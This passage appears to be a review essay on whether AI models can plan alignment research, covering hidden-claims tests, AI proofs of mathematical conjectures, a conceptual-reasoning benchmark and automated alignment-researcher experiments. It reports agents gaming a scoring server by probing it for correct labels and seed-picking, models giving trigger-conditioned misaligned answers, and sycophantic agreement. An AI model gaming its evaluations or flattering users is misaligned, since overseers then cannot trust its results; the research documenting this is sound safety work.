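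The table gives the results with 64 proposals. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are averages over four runs.

| Paper | Subject | Hidden claims | Found by any model | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | Training a model on a description of its intended values | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | Whether models notice that someone else wrote part of their reply | 12 | 10 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
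| *Alignment Pretraining* | How early training data affects alignment | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | Misbehaviour that appears only after certain cues | 7 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Roytburg noted how much the papers differed. The share of hidden claims recovered varied more across papers (standard deviation 0.158) than across models (0.112), but that result depends on *Conditional Misalignment*. On the other three papers, the seven models recovered an average of 54%, 52% and 45% of the hidden claims, a narrower range than the models' own averages on those papers, which ran from 37% to 68%.

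*Conditional Misalignment* reports that models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish passed a standard test for misalignment but gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. The seven ideas-generating models could read this finding, and all of them could suggest changing the proportion of poisonous recipes or trying to remove the effect with further safety training. None connected the finding to inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers explicitly ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. Five of the seven hidden claims were about that technique, so the low score mostly reflects one missed connection.

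Roytburg then revealed one of the five claims to GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The models found the most closely related claim in about a quarter of runs, but in 35 runs none found either of the two deepest claims. This result is better evidence of a limit than the original score, because the revealed claim had already shown that inoculation prompting was relevant.

Surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did at least as well as Fable 5 on every paper. Fable 5 may have worse taste in follow-up experiments, or the test may measure something other than taste, such as how conventional a model's ideas are. With four proposals per paper, Fable 5 found an average of 6.5 of the 36 hidden claims, and with 64 proposals it found 16.2. A team would have to run many experiments to benefit from the longer list, unless the model could also identify the ones that mattered.

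### Objections to the hidden-experiments test

A reader working on a similar benchmark pointed out an error in the check for memorised papers. Roytburg had reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised *Alignment Pretraining*, but the model was released in October 2025 and the paper came out that December. Roytburg accepted the correction and ran a different check, asking models to guess each paper's authors from its title. No model could name anyone who wrote *Alignment Pretraining*. Some named four of the five people who wrote *Conditional Misalignment*, probably because the same team had written a well-known earlier paper. The reader doubted that the models had memorised any of the papers, and recommended asking them to recall the contents instead of the authors' names.

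The reader worried more about the small number of papers and runs, and about whether the instructions brought out the models' best work. Four papers can't represent alignment research, especially when one of them accounts for most of the variation. Roytburg also chose papers with a striking main finding and thorough controls. The reader objected that much research doesn't have this structure, and that some findings leave a team with many reasonable next steps.

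Good ideas can therefore count as misses. For the fish recipes, Opus 4.8 proposed testing how closely a question must relate to fish before the model misbehaves. GPT-5.5 proposed reversing the data, so that the fish recipes were safe and the others poisonous. Sonnet 4.6 proposed testing whether a red-teamer who didn't know about the fish could find the trained model's trigger. All three test something important about the finding, and the last seems particularly relevant to safety, since a developer checking a new model wouldn't know the trigger either.

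Using Opus 4.8 at every stage adds further uncertainty. It divided the papers into claims, judged the matches and was one of the models tested. Its own scores were not high, so any bias in its own favour seems small. But GPT-5.5 divided the same papers into 1.2 to 1.5 times as many claims, so the number of hidden claims depends partly on which model divides the papers.

### Comparing the two fields

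Models beat the best experts on TasteVal but found only two of the seven hidden claims in an alignment paper. These results don't show that models plan machine learning experiments well and alignment experiments badly, because the two tests are scored differently. On TasteVal, any plan that raises the score counts, even one that no expert would have chosen, whereas Roytburg's test measures agreement with what one team did. No people took Roytburg's test, and another alignment researcher who read about the fish recipes might not have thought of inoculation prompting either.

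The evidence from machine learning for a difference between scored and unscored problems is somewhat better. Opus 5.0 was about half as efficient when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score. When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open research questions with no score to follow, the agents drifted to easier questions. Some alignment problems do have a score, including one in TasteVal on resisting adversarial prompts. If models turn out to plan alignment research less well, the most likely reason is that so many of its questions lack a score. If that is the reason, models should plan research on jailbreak defences better than research on scheming.

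A direct comparison would need the same models, people, coding agent and computing budget in both fields. For the alignment half, researchers could train models with a hidden flaw whose cause they know, as in the fish recipes, and count the computing hours each participant uses before correctly explaining the misbehaviour. This would produce a compute multiplier for alignment, at least for flaws that researchers already know how to create.

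## New concepts and arguments that experiments cannot settle

None of the solutions that models produced in TasteVal contained a newly invented method, but the problems didn't require one. Research can also be new because it solves a problem somebody else has stated, or because it introduces a concept that changes what the problem is. Some questions depend on arguments that no experiment or proof can test, such as whether a definition of deception captures what people fear. Progress on those questions requires telling good arguments from bad ones. In 2026, AI systems became very good at solving stated problems in mathematics. There is much less evidence that they can invent useful concepts, but their judgement of arguments is improving steadily.

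### Solving problems that people had stated

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) quotes mathematicians who took this as proof that AI can have original ideas. An early version of GPT-6 Astra then solved ten major open problems. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026).

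OpenAI published far more on 6 October. As thezvi describes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given one model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to find a full solution even if the problem was open. The model produced 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families. The manuscripts covered 90 of the top 500 problems in one ranking of open questions in mathematics. Solutions took about three hours of computing on average.

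One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had stated in 2002. A unique game has variables that can each take one of k values, and constraints that link pairs of variables. Once a player fixes one variable in a pair, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. For example, with ten possible values, a constraint might require that

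$$x_2 - x_1 \equiv 3 \pmod{10}$$

If some assignment satisfies every constraint, finding it is easy. The player guesses a value for one variable, works out the variables linked to it, and tries another guess if a contradiction appears. This method breaks down if even a small share of the constraints conflict with the rest. Khot conjectured that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is some k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish between

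- games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints, and
- games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ.

When both numbers are 0.01, the task is to distinguish games that are 99% solvable from games that are at most 1% solvable. If this task is NP-hard, a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

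The Unique Games Conjecture matters because of what it implies about other problems. In Max-Cut, for example, the aim is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture has similar consequences for many other optimisation problems.

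Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for many years. Her first reaction was that the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", because much of it was unclear and it referred to a lot of earlier work without explaining it. But she said it introduced a completely new construction. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but at that point hardly anyone understood how the proof worked. Few experts had expected it so soon. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls thinking in January that a proof was 10 to 20 years away.

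### Whether the proofs were original

Shortly before the October release, the alignment researcher Ruthenis had called all AI-generated mathematics so far "conceptually stale". Ruthenis argued that the models had combined known pieces in known ways, and that people had failed to do the same only because the work was laborious. Models had already produced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a $1 million prize. Ruthenis thought it telling that this came before even one small conceptual insight.

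A reader replying to Ruthenis suggested a way to recognise deeper originality. When the best mathematicians do great work, others have to learn new ways of thinking to follow it, which can take months. The reader thought AI proofs had not required this, because specialists with the right background could understand them at once.

The Unique Games proof is a good counterexample to Ruthenis's claim. Moshkovitz knew the earlier attempts well and still saw something new in it. Quick reading was also not enough to understand the proof, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reader had made an exception for poorly explained proofs and this was one. According to Gasarch, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one.

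Other results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 Pro proved a 1966 conjecture about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Every work on the subject since 1935 had moved from analysis to probability, but this proof did not. In November, Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation. Amnon Shashua told Globes, in *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026), that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used. Shashua runs an AI startup and has a commercial interest in such claims, but Moshkovitz has no obvious reason to exaggerate the abilities of a system that had just solved her problem.

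Language models can therefore be original, at least if originality includes finding a construction that experts had missed for two decades. The construction may recombine older ideas, but so does most human mathematics. Gasarch makes this point ironically when he says that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well.

Complexity theory sometimes has a stricter test of whether an idea is new. Theorems called barrier results show that a family of techniques cannot settle a particular question. For example, an argument cannot settle whether P equals NP if it would still hold when every program could consult the same hypothetical helper, called an oracle. Any proof that does settle the question must use something outside that family. Alignment researchers have no comparable theorems, so they have to rely on opinion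 to decide whether an idea is new.

### What the proofs leave open

Because Khot had stated the problem precisely, the model didn't have to decide what was worth proving or what would count as success. Everyone in the field knew the target. When rumours of an AI proof spread, three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own, as Quanta Magazine reported in *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

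The ten Astra results show how much it helps to have a good question to work on. One result was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. Once people knew the question was within reach, they got two earlier models, Sol and Fable, to prove the same thing in ordinary chats. thezvi concludes that often the only obstacle is that nobody has asked the right question. Mathematicians have already written down thousands of such questions, but alignment researchers are often stuck on formulating them.

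Mathematicians can also check a proof without understanding it. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* (2026) describes a 17-million-line Lean proof with no accompanying paper in ordinary language. Within a day, volunteers had run it through several independent checkers, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified it. Mathematicians can now rely on the theorem while they work out why it is true.

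The statement of the theorem was certified as well as the proof. Gasarch points out that a checker might otherwise verify a different theorem from the intended one, if somebody translated the statement into Lean incorrectly. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts can compare the Lean version with a statement they have agreed on for generations. A team that wanted to prove that a model never deceives its users would have no agreed statement to compare with.

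### Concepts that change the problem

Khot received the Nevanlinna Prize, then one of the highest honours in theoretical computer science, in 2014, mainly for defining the unique games problem. Nobody had yet proved the conjecture about it. Before 2002, researchers had many separate puzzles about which optimisation problems are hard to approximate. Khot's definition gave them a single question whose answer would settle many of these puzzles, and they learned a great deal by assuming the answer. The AI system solved the problem in 2026, after Khot had already become famous for defining it.

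Researchers saw how useful Khot's concept was within a few years, and by 2004 Khot and three colleagues had linked it to Max-Cut. That is quick by historical standards. *Grant Sanderson*, Patel's July 2026 interview with a mathematics educator, has a chapter on how confirming a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Bernhard Riemann, for instance, described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein used it in his theory of gravity in 1915. A developer can't train a model on feedback that takes sixty years to arrive, and can't easily test whether a model is good at inventing concepts.

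The remaining evidence is mostly testimony from people who have tried to use AI for this kind of work. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski (2024) complained that language models were helpful with programming but gave "just garbage" on technical alignment. Demski works on agent foundations and has in mind a kind of mathematical philosophy in which researchers turn an informal idea about agents into axioms. Programmers also turn informal descriptions into a formal language, so Demski was unsure why models were so much better at programming.

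Some people Demski asked thought mathematical philosophy had less training data, and others thought it was just harder. Demski accepted both as partial explanations, but Demski's description of the models suggests a third. When a model wrote bad code, Demski could keep pointing out what was wrong until the code worked. In philosophical discussions, the models enthusiastically agreed with whatever Demski said and repeated it back. Agreeing with the user does more damage in philosophy because users can't run a definition they like and see it fail, as they can with a program. Claude also kept proposing Constitutional AI, a training method its developer had invented, as the solution to whatever problem they were discussing.

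Most of this experience was with models older than Claude 3, and Demski had run no systematic experiments. Demski also noted that models help beginners more than experts, so the contrast might partly reflect Demski's being a better safety researcher than programmer. The complaint is now mainly of historical interest, but Ruthenis made a similar one in September 2026, after two years of rapid progress, and described models as completely inept at conceptually new work in mathematics and elsewhere. In the same discussion, the reader who had proposed the test of originality reported using models mostly for looking things up, copyediting and the occasional script. That reader had never seriously tried them as research partners, and so asked not to be counted as evidence against them.

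These accounts are consistent with Africa's estimate that AI gives only modest help with formalisation, but they come from a few people and are probably not independent. Agent foundations researchers read one another's posts, and someone who expects no help may give up on a model early. Ruthenis also wrote before the Unique Games proof, and had said that if models could produce conceptually new mathematics, the ability might extend well beyond mathematics.

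Another participant proposed a much more informative experiment. Developers would train a large model on data that contained nothing about some deep subject, such as general relativity, then give it one textbook and assign it research that a good graduate student could do. The participant expected the model to manage the calculations but fail to set up problems the right way. The experiment would separate using a recently learned concept from recalling thousands of worked examples. It would be expensive, though, because developers would have to train the model from scratch, and it would still test the use of a concept that people had invented. A harder version would withhold the textbook and test whether the model came up with anything like relativity from the experimental results that puzzled physicists in 1900.

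Expert opinion is a poor substitute for such experiments, because people misjudge new ideas that they have only read about. Chenglei Si and colleagues showed this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), one of the linked studies that Kanke cites. In earlier ratings, a model's ideas had seemed more novel than human ones. To follow this up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from either the model or a human. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

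Once the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This erased the AI ideas' earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The model dated from 2024, and the ideas were about language processing, where three months of work is enough to test an idea. Newer models may well do better. But the study shows that experts' impressions of novelty can change a lot once an idea is carried out, and it is often unclear what the equivalent work would be for a new concept in the theory of agents.

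### Judging arguments that nobody can test

Researchers may be able to judge arguments about a question even when they can't agree on the answer. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, may still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare fails if the defender has restricted the theory to finite cases. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a benchmark presented in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. LMCA is the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which they introduced in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026). The team, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, defines conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions that have little empirical evidence and no answer anyone can practically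 verify.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Items in the index | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a stated position | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that ought to be consistent | 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | 100 |

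In one LMCA item, the position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three human raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique points out that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

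A model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, as Epoch AI explains on its page about the benchmark. Even a perfect judge would score below 100 because the human ratings are noisy. Cooper and colleagues estimate this maximum at about 85, based on the agreement between raters.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether separate copies of a model give answers that fit together. One of its 18 types of constraint is that a claim A must be at least as probable as A and B together:

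$$P(A) \geq P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% probability that some future AI systems will be able to suffer, and another copy gives a 40% probability that some will be able to suffer and will also have legal rights. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, even though nobody knows the right answer, because the second claim includes the first and so cannot be more probable. A model that always answered 50% would pass this consistency check without understanding anything, so passing proves much less than failing.

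DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) covers situations in which an agent's choice is informative about what similar agents or predictors do. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box, or the closed box and another that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to leave the other one behind, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, players who take only the closed box get $900,000 on average, and those who take both get

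$$0.1 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + \$1{,}000 = \$101{,}000$$

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, based on these averages. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way. A question about what each theory recommends has a correct answer, but philosophers disagree about what a player should do. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's 130 questions about attitudes on such issues don't count towards the score. Random guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right.

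### Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index

The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100. With the weights and ceilings in the table, the best score that Cooper and colleagues think a model could realistically get is

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, 73.6 ± 2.1 (95% confidence interval). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. If that continued, newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would score somewhat higher. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start approaching its ceiling around August 2027. DTBench was already near its ceiling, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98% of the questions correctly.

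The total needs some care to interpret because 40% of it comes from ACCoRD and DTBench, which a program can score by logic or against a list of correct answers. LMCA bears most directly on arguments nobody can test, but a model with perfect scores on the other two would need only 56 on LMCA to match Opus 5's total of 73.6.

Scores on an earlier version of LMCA support Demski's complaint about the models of the time. Cooper and colleagues measured how often each model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to errors where the human rater saw a large difference in quality. Random ratings gave an error of 0.173. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, got 0.148, about a seventh lower. GPT-5, from August 2025, got 0.080, less than half the error of random ratings.

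Extra reasoning hardly helped when Cooper and colleagues let models think at length before rating. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. They suspect that developers had trained this thinking on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy. Leike's team found something similar with hard fuzzy tasks. If this is still true, models' strong results in mathematics are a poor guide to how well they will judge an argument about scheming. However, the models tested are more than a year old, and the steady rise in the index since then shows that their successors have improved at conceptual reasoning by some means.

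### Whose judgement LMCA measures

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 arguments, more than half, have only one rating. A model that learned Cooper's particular standards would score well even where those standards were mistaken.

Cooper and colleagues checked whether other people agree. For 52 critiques in the earlier version, four to six raters first worked separately and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. On a scale where 0 means identical ratings, the raters' first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final scores by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5's scores differed from that average by 0.17. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because their own ratings went into the average, but their first scores were already fairly close to it.

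Most disagreements among the LMCA raters came from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail an objection needs, and discussion resolved all but three of the large ones. Raters could agree on the strength of a critique even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. In TASTE, by contrast, discussion did not raise overall agreement about which research proposals were better. Alignment researchers may therefore find it easier to agree on whether an argument works than on which project to spend the next four months on. But the LMCA raters were a small group who work on similar questions, and a more varied group might agree less.

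Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could also get a good score by picking up on style, because critiques written by models are mostly weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are nearly always strong. That would be a serious problem if developers used LMCA for training, since the model might learn to prefer arguments written in Emery Cooper's style.

Some people doubt that developers should try to improve AI systems' conceptual reasoning. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming coherently. The essay that williawa criticises acknowledges this danger but predicts that better conceptual reasoning will speed up safety research more than scheming. The disagreement is mostly about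 what a slightly misaligned model lacks. Better conceptual reasoning could be dangerous if the model has aims but cannot yet work out what they imply, and would do less harm if it has no lasting aims to reason about. This is a conceptual question that experiments on today's models can only partly answer.

Even an excellent judge of arguments may have poor research taste. Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index but did no better than guessing on TASTE's main test. This gap is not so surprising, because each LMCA item supplies both a position and an objection, and the model only has to decide whether the objection succeeds. Someone else has already decided that the position is worth discussing. LMCA can also test whether models come up with good objections. One model writes a new argument against a position, and another rates it after seeing human ratings of existing arguments. Cooper and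 colleagues find the second model's ratings fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index. It would measure a more creative skill than the current version, although people would still choose the positions.

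## Replacing taste with many cheap experiments

An AI system that cannot tell good research ideas from bad ones could still make progress by trying them all and keeping whatever works. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of taste. Agents that run experiments very cheaply could reach the same findings by brute force as a researcher with excellent taste.

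Simple arithmetic supports this up to a point. If each idea works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose 30% of a good researcher's ideas work, but only 2% of an agent's. A researcher who tests four ideas has a 76% chance of at least one success, and an agent that tests 150 has a 95% chance. But if the agent's 150 ideas are really five ideas with small variations, its chance falls to about 10%. The agent also needs a reliable way to recognise the idea that worked. In two experiments in 2026, automated alignment researchers were given a score and searched for ideas that raised it.

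### Nine agents and one score

The first experiment, from April, was about weak-to-strong supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. A weak model labels the training data, and a stronger model learns from those partly wrong labels. The measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the stronger model does no better than the weak one and 1 if it reaches its ceiling, the accuracy it would get after training on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the stronger model gets 64.6% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means it gets 79.4%.

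In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a task in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

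Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, a store for code, and a server that returned the PGR of submitted predictions. The agents chose their own ideas and experiments, and sometimes succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One of the stranger methods, which had a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representations, for instance because similar examples had the same label.

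The two researchers who set the human baseline only tuned existing methods, and if they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. On this problem, a few days of cheap search by agents beat a week of skilled human work, but because the baseline was modest, the result doesn't show that an agent's average idea was better than a person's. Wen and colleagues conclude that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or only diversity.

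### Transfer to other tasks

The server calculated PGR from the correct labels. Nobody will have those labels when supervising a model on questions that people can't answer, so the agents had help that would be missing in the situation the experiment is meant to represent. This may not matter if methods found using labels also work where there are none, so transfer to new tasks is more important than the PGR of 0.97.

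The evidence on whether the agents' methods transfer to other tasks is mixed. Wen and colleagues applied the best method to judging answers in mathematics, where its PGR was 0.94, and in coding, where it was 0.47, still twice the human baseline. A second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied on the strong model's ability without training, which was much weaker in coding.

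Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one way of doing it. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

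Even if results transferred perfectly between today's tasks, they might not hold for future models. Burns and colleagues point out that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate a weak model's errors. Today's models were also trained on many human-level answers, which may make their knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

### How the agents gamed the score

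On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to perform best and used it to train the next one.

Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent would submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the version that scored higher had the right answer. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between the weak model and the ceiling, one answer changes PGR by 0.005, which is visible if the server reports enough digits.

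None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but agents found new ways around each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts in mathematics and coding also passed a test on data from a different source, the usual way to catch a method that has only learned the quirks of its training data. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, which were harder to game.

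### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model of two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip, and each search lasted up to 48 hours. The agents proposed about 1,600 methods in all.

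Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed, and then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score

$$(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 0.4$$

An ordinary average would give 0.57. The geometric mean lowers the score of a method that improves one benchmark much less than the others, and a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

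The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success). All ten also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains largely held in Petri, an automated auditing tool, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is more encouraging than April's attempt with Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri audit itself, which covered only the ten failures.

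### Thirty ideas from experienced researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with people's ideas. They recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. These researchers contributed 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues carried out every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%.

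The comparison is very unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had to submit a complete plan before seeing any results, whereas agents got a score after every attempt and could revise. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores for each failure, so luck inflates it.

The agents needed hours of feedback to pass the best human idea, 9.7 on deception and 14.5 on jailbreaks. Until then, all their attempts were worse than what one researcher had proposed without running any experiments. However, on three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero once Chen and colleagues had excluded ideas that damaged the model's general abilities.

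The best human idea and the best agent method for deception also shared a mechanism: both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. The researcher concentrated training on prompts where the model gave in. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model had to respond to the statement's truth instead of contradicting everything. Refinements like this are easier to find with a score to guide the search.

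A fairer test would let researchers revise their ideas for two days, with a coding agent to run the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn did something similar for machine learning problems. Their best model used computing time about twice as efficiently as the best expert. The agents would still be cheaper in such a test, since they cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

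Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. They gave one human idea to each of 30 new runs and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these.

That conclusion needs a qualification, which they partly provide. Every run, whether or not it included a human idea, began with a survey of published methods that other agents had compiled, so the agents always had plenty of human ideas to draw on. The experiment shows only that adding one more made little difference.

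### Many agents, few ideas

Agents that share a model often have similar ideas, which weakens the case for relying on many experiments. In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without this brief human direction, the agents quickly settled on a few approaches. They still scored almost three times the human baseline, but they progressed more slowly and reached a lower final PGR.

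More detailed direction made the results worse. Agents did badly when Wen and colleagues imposed a fixed sequence of steps, because they rushed into full experiments without first testing the assumption behind an idea. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also failed, because the list was heavily skewed towards a few approaches and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work.

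Both teams measured diversity by sorting ideas into families of methods and calculating the Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the share of ideas in family i. If the agents use eight families equally, H is 3 bits, and if they use only one, H is 0. In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave five agents working on jailbreaks five different human ideas. These teams started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 when all five agents shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which is what they would get if 92% of their ideas came from one family and 8% from another.

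The same thing happens in capabilities research. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents improving a language model with 447 datasets available. Within an hour, all four had picked the same collection of reasoning examples as their main source, and none ran a controlled comparison with another. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) treats such narrowing as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. Agents repeat the kinds of change that reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system hasn't improved.

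It is less clear how much convergence slows progress. In the August study, the breadth of a team's ideas was unrelated to its progress, and the jailbreak teams that began with five different ideas did no better than the others. This seems to conflict with the April result. One possible reason is that the August agents had a survey of methods known to work on their problem, so the popular methods they converged on were often good ones. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals used a single published technique. Differences between the models and the problems could also explain the conflict, and nobody has run the experiment that would separate these explanations.

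Forcing agents to be original had mixed results. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which a model rejected any proposal it considered too predictable. For sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the Petri audit. For power seeking, the best score stayed at 41%, but the winning method did much better in the audit.

### Diminishing returns

The agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. The later gains may also have been worth less than they appeared. Chen and colleagues chose four methods from different points in the deception rankings and four from different points in the rankings for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads), then ran 100 Petri audits on each. The table gives the average audit scores, on a scale where 10 is the worst behaviour.

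| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with the lowest-ranked method | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

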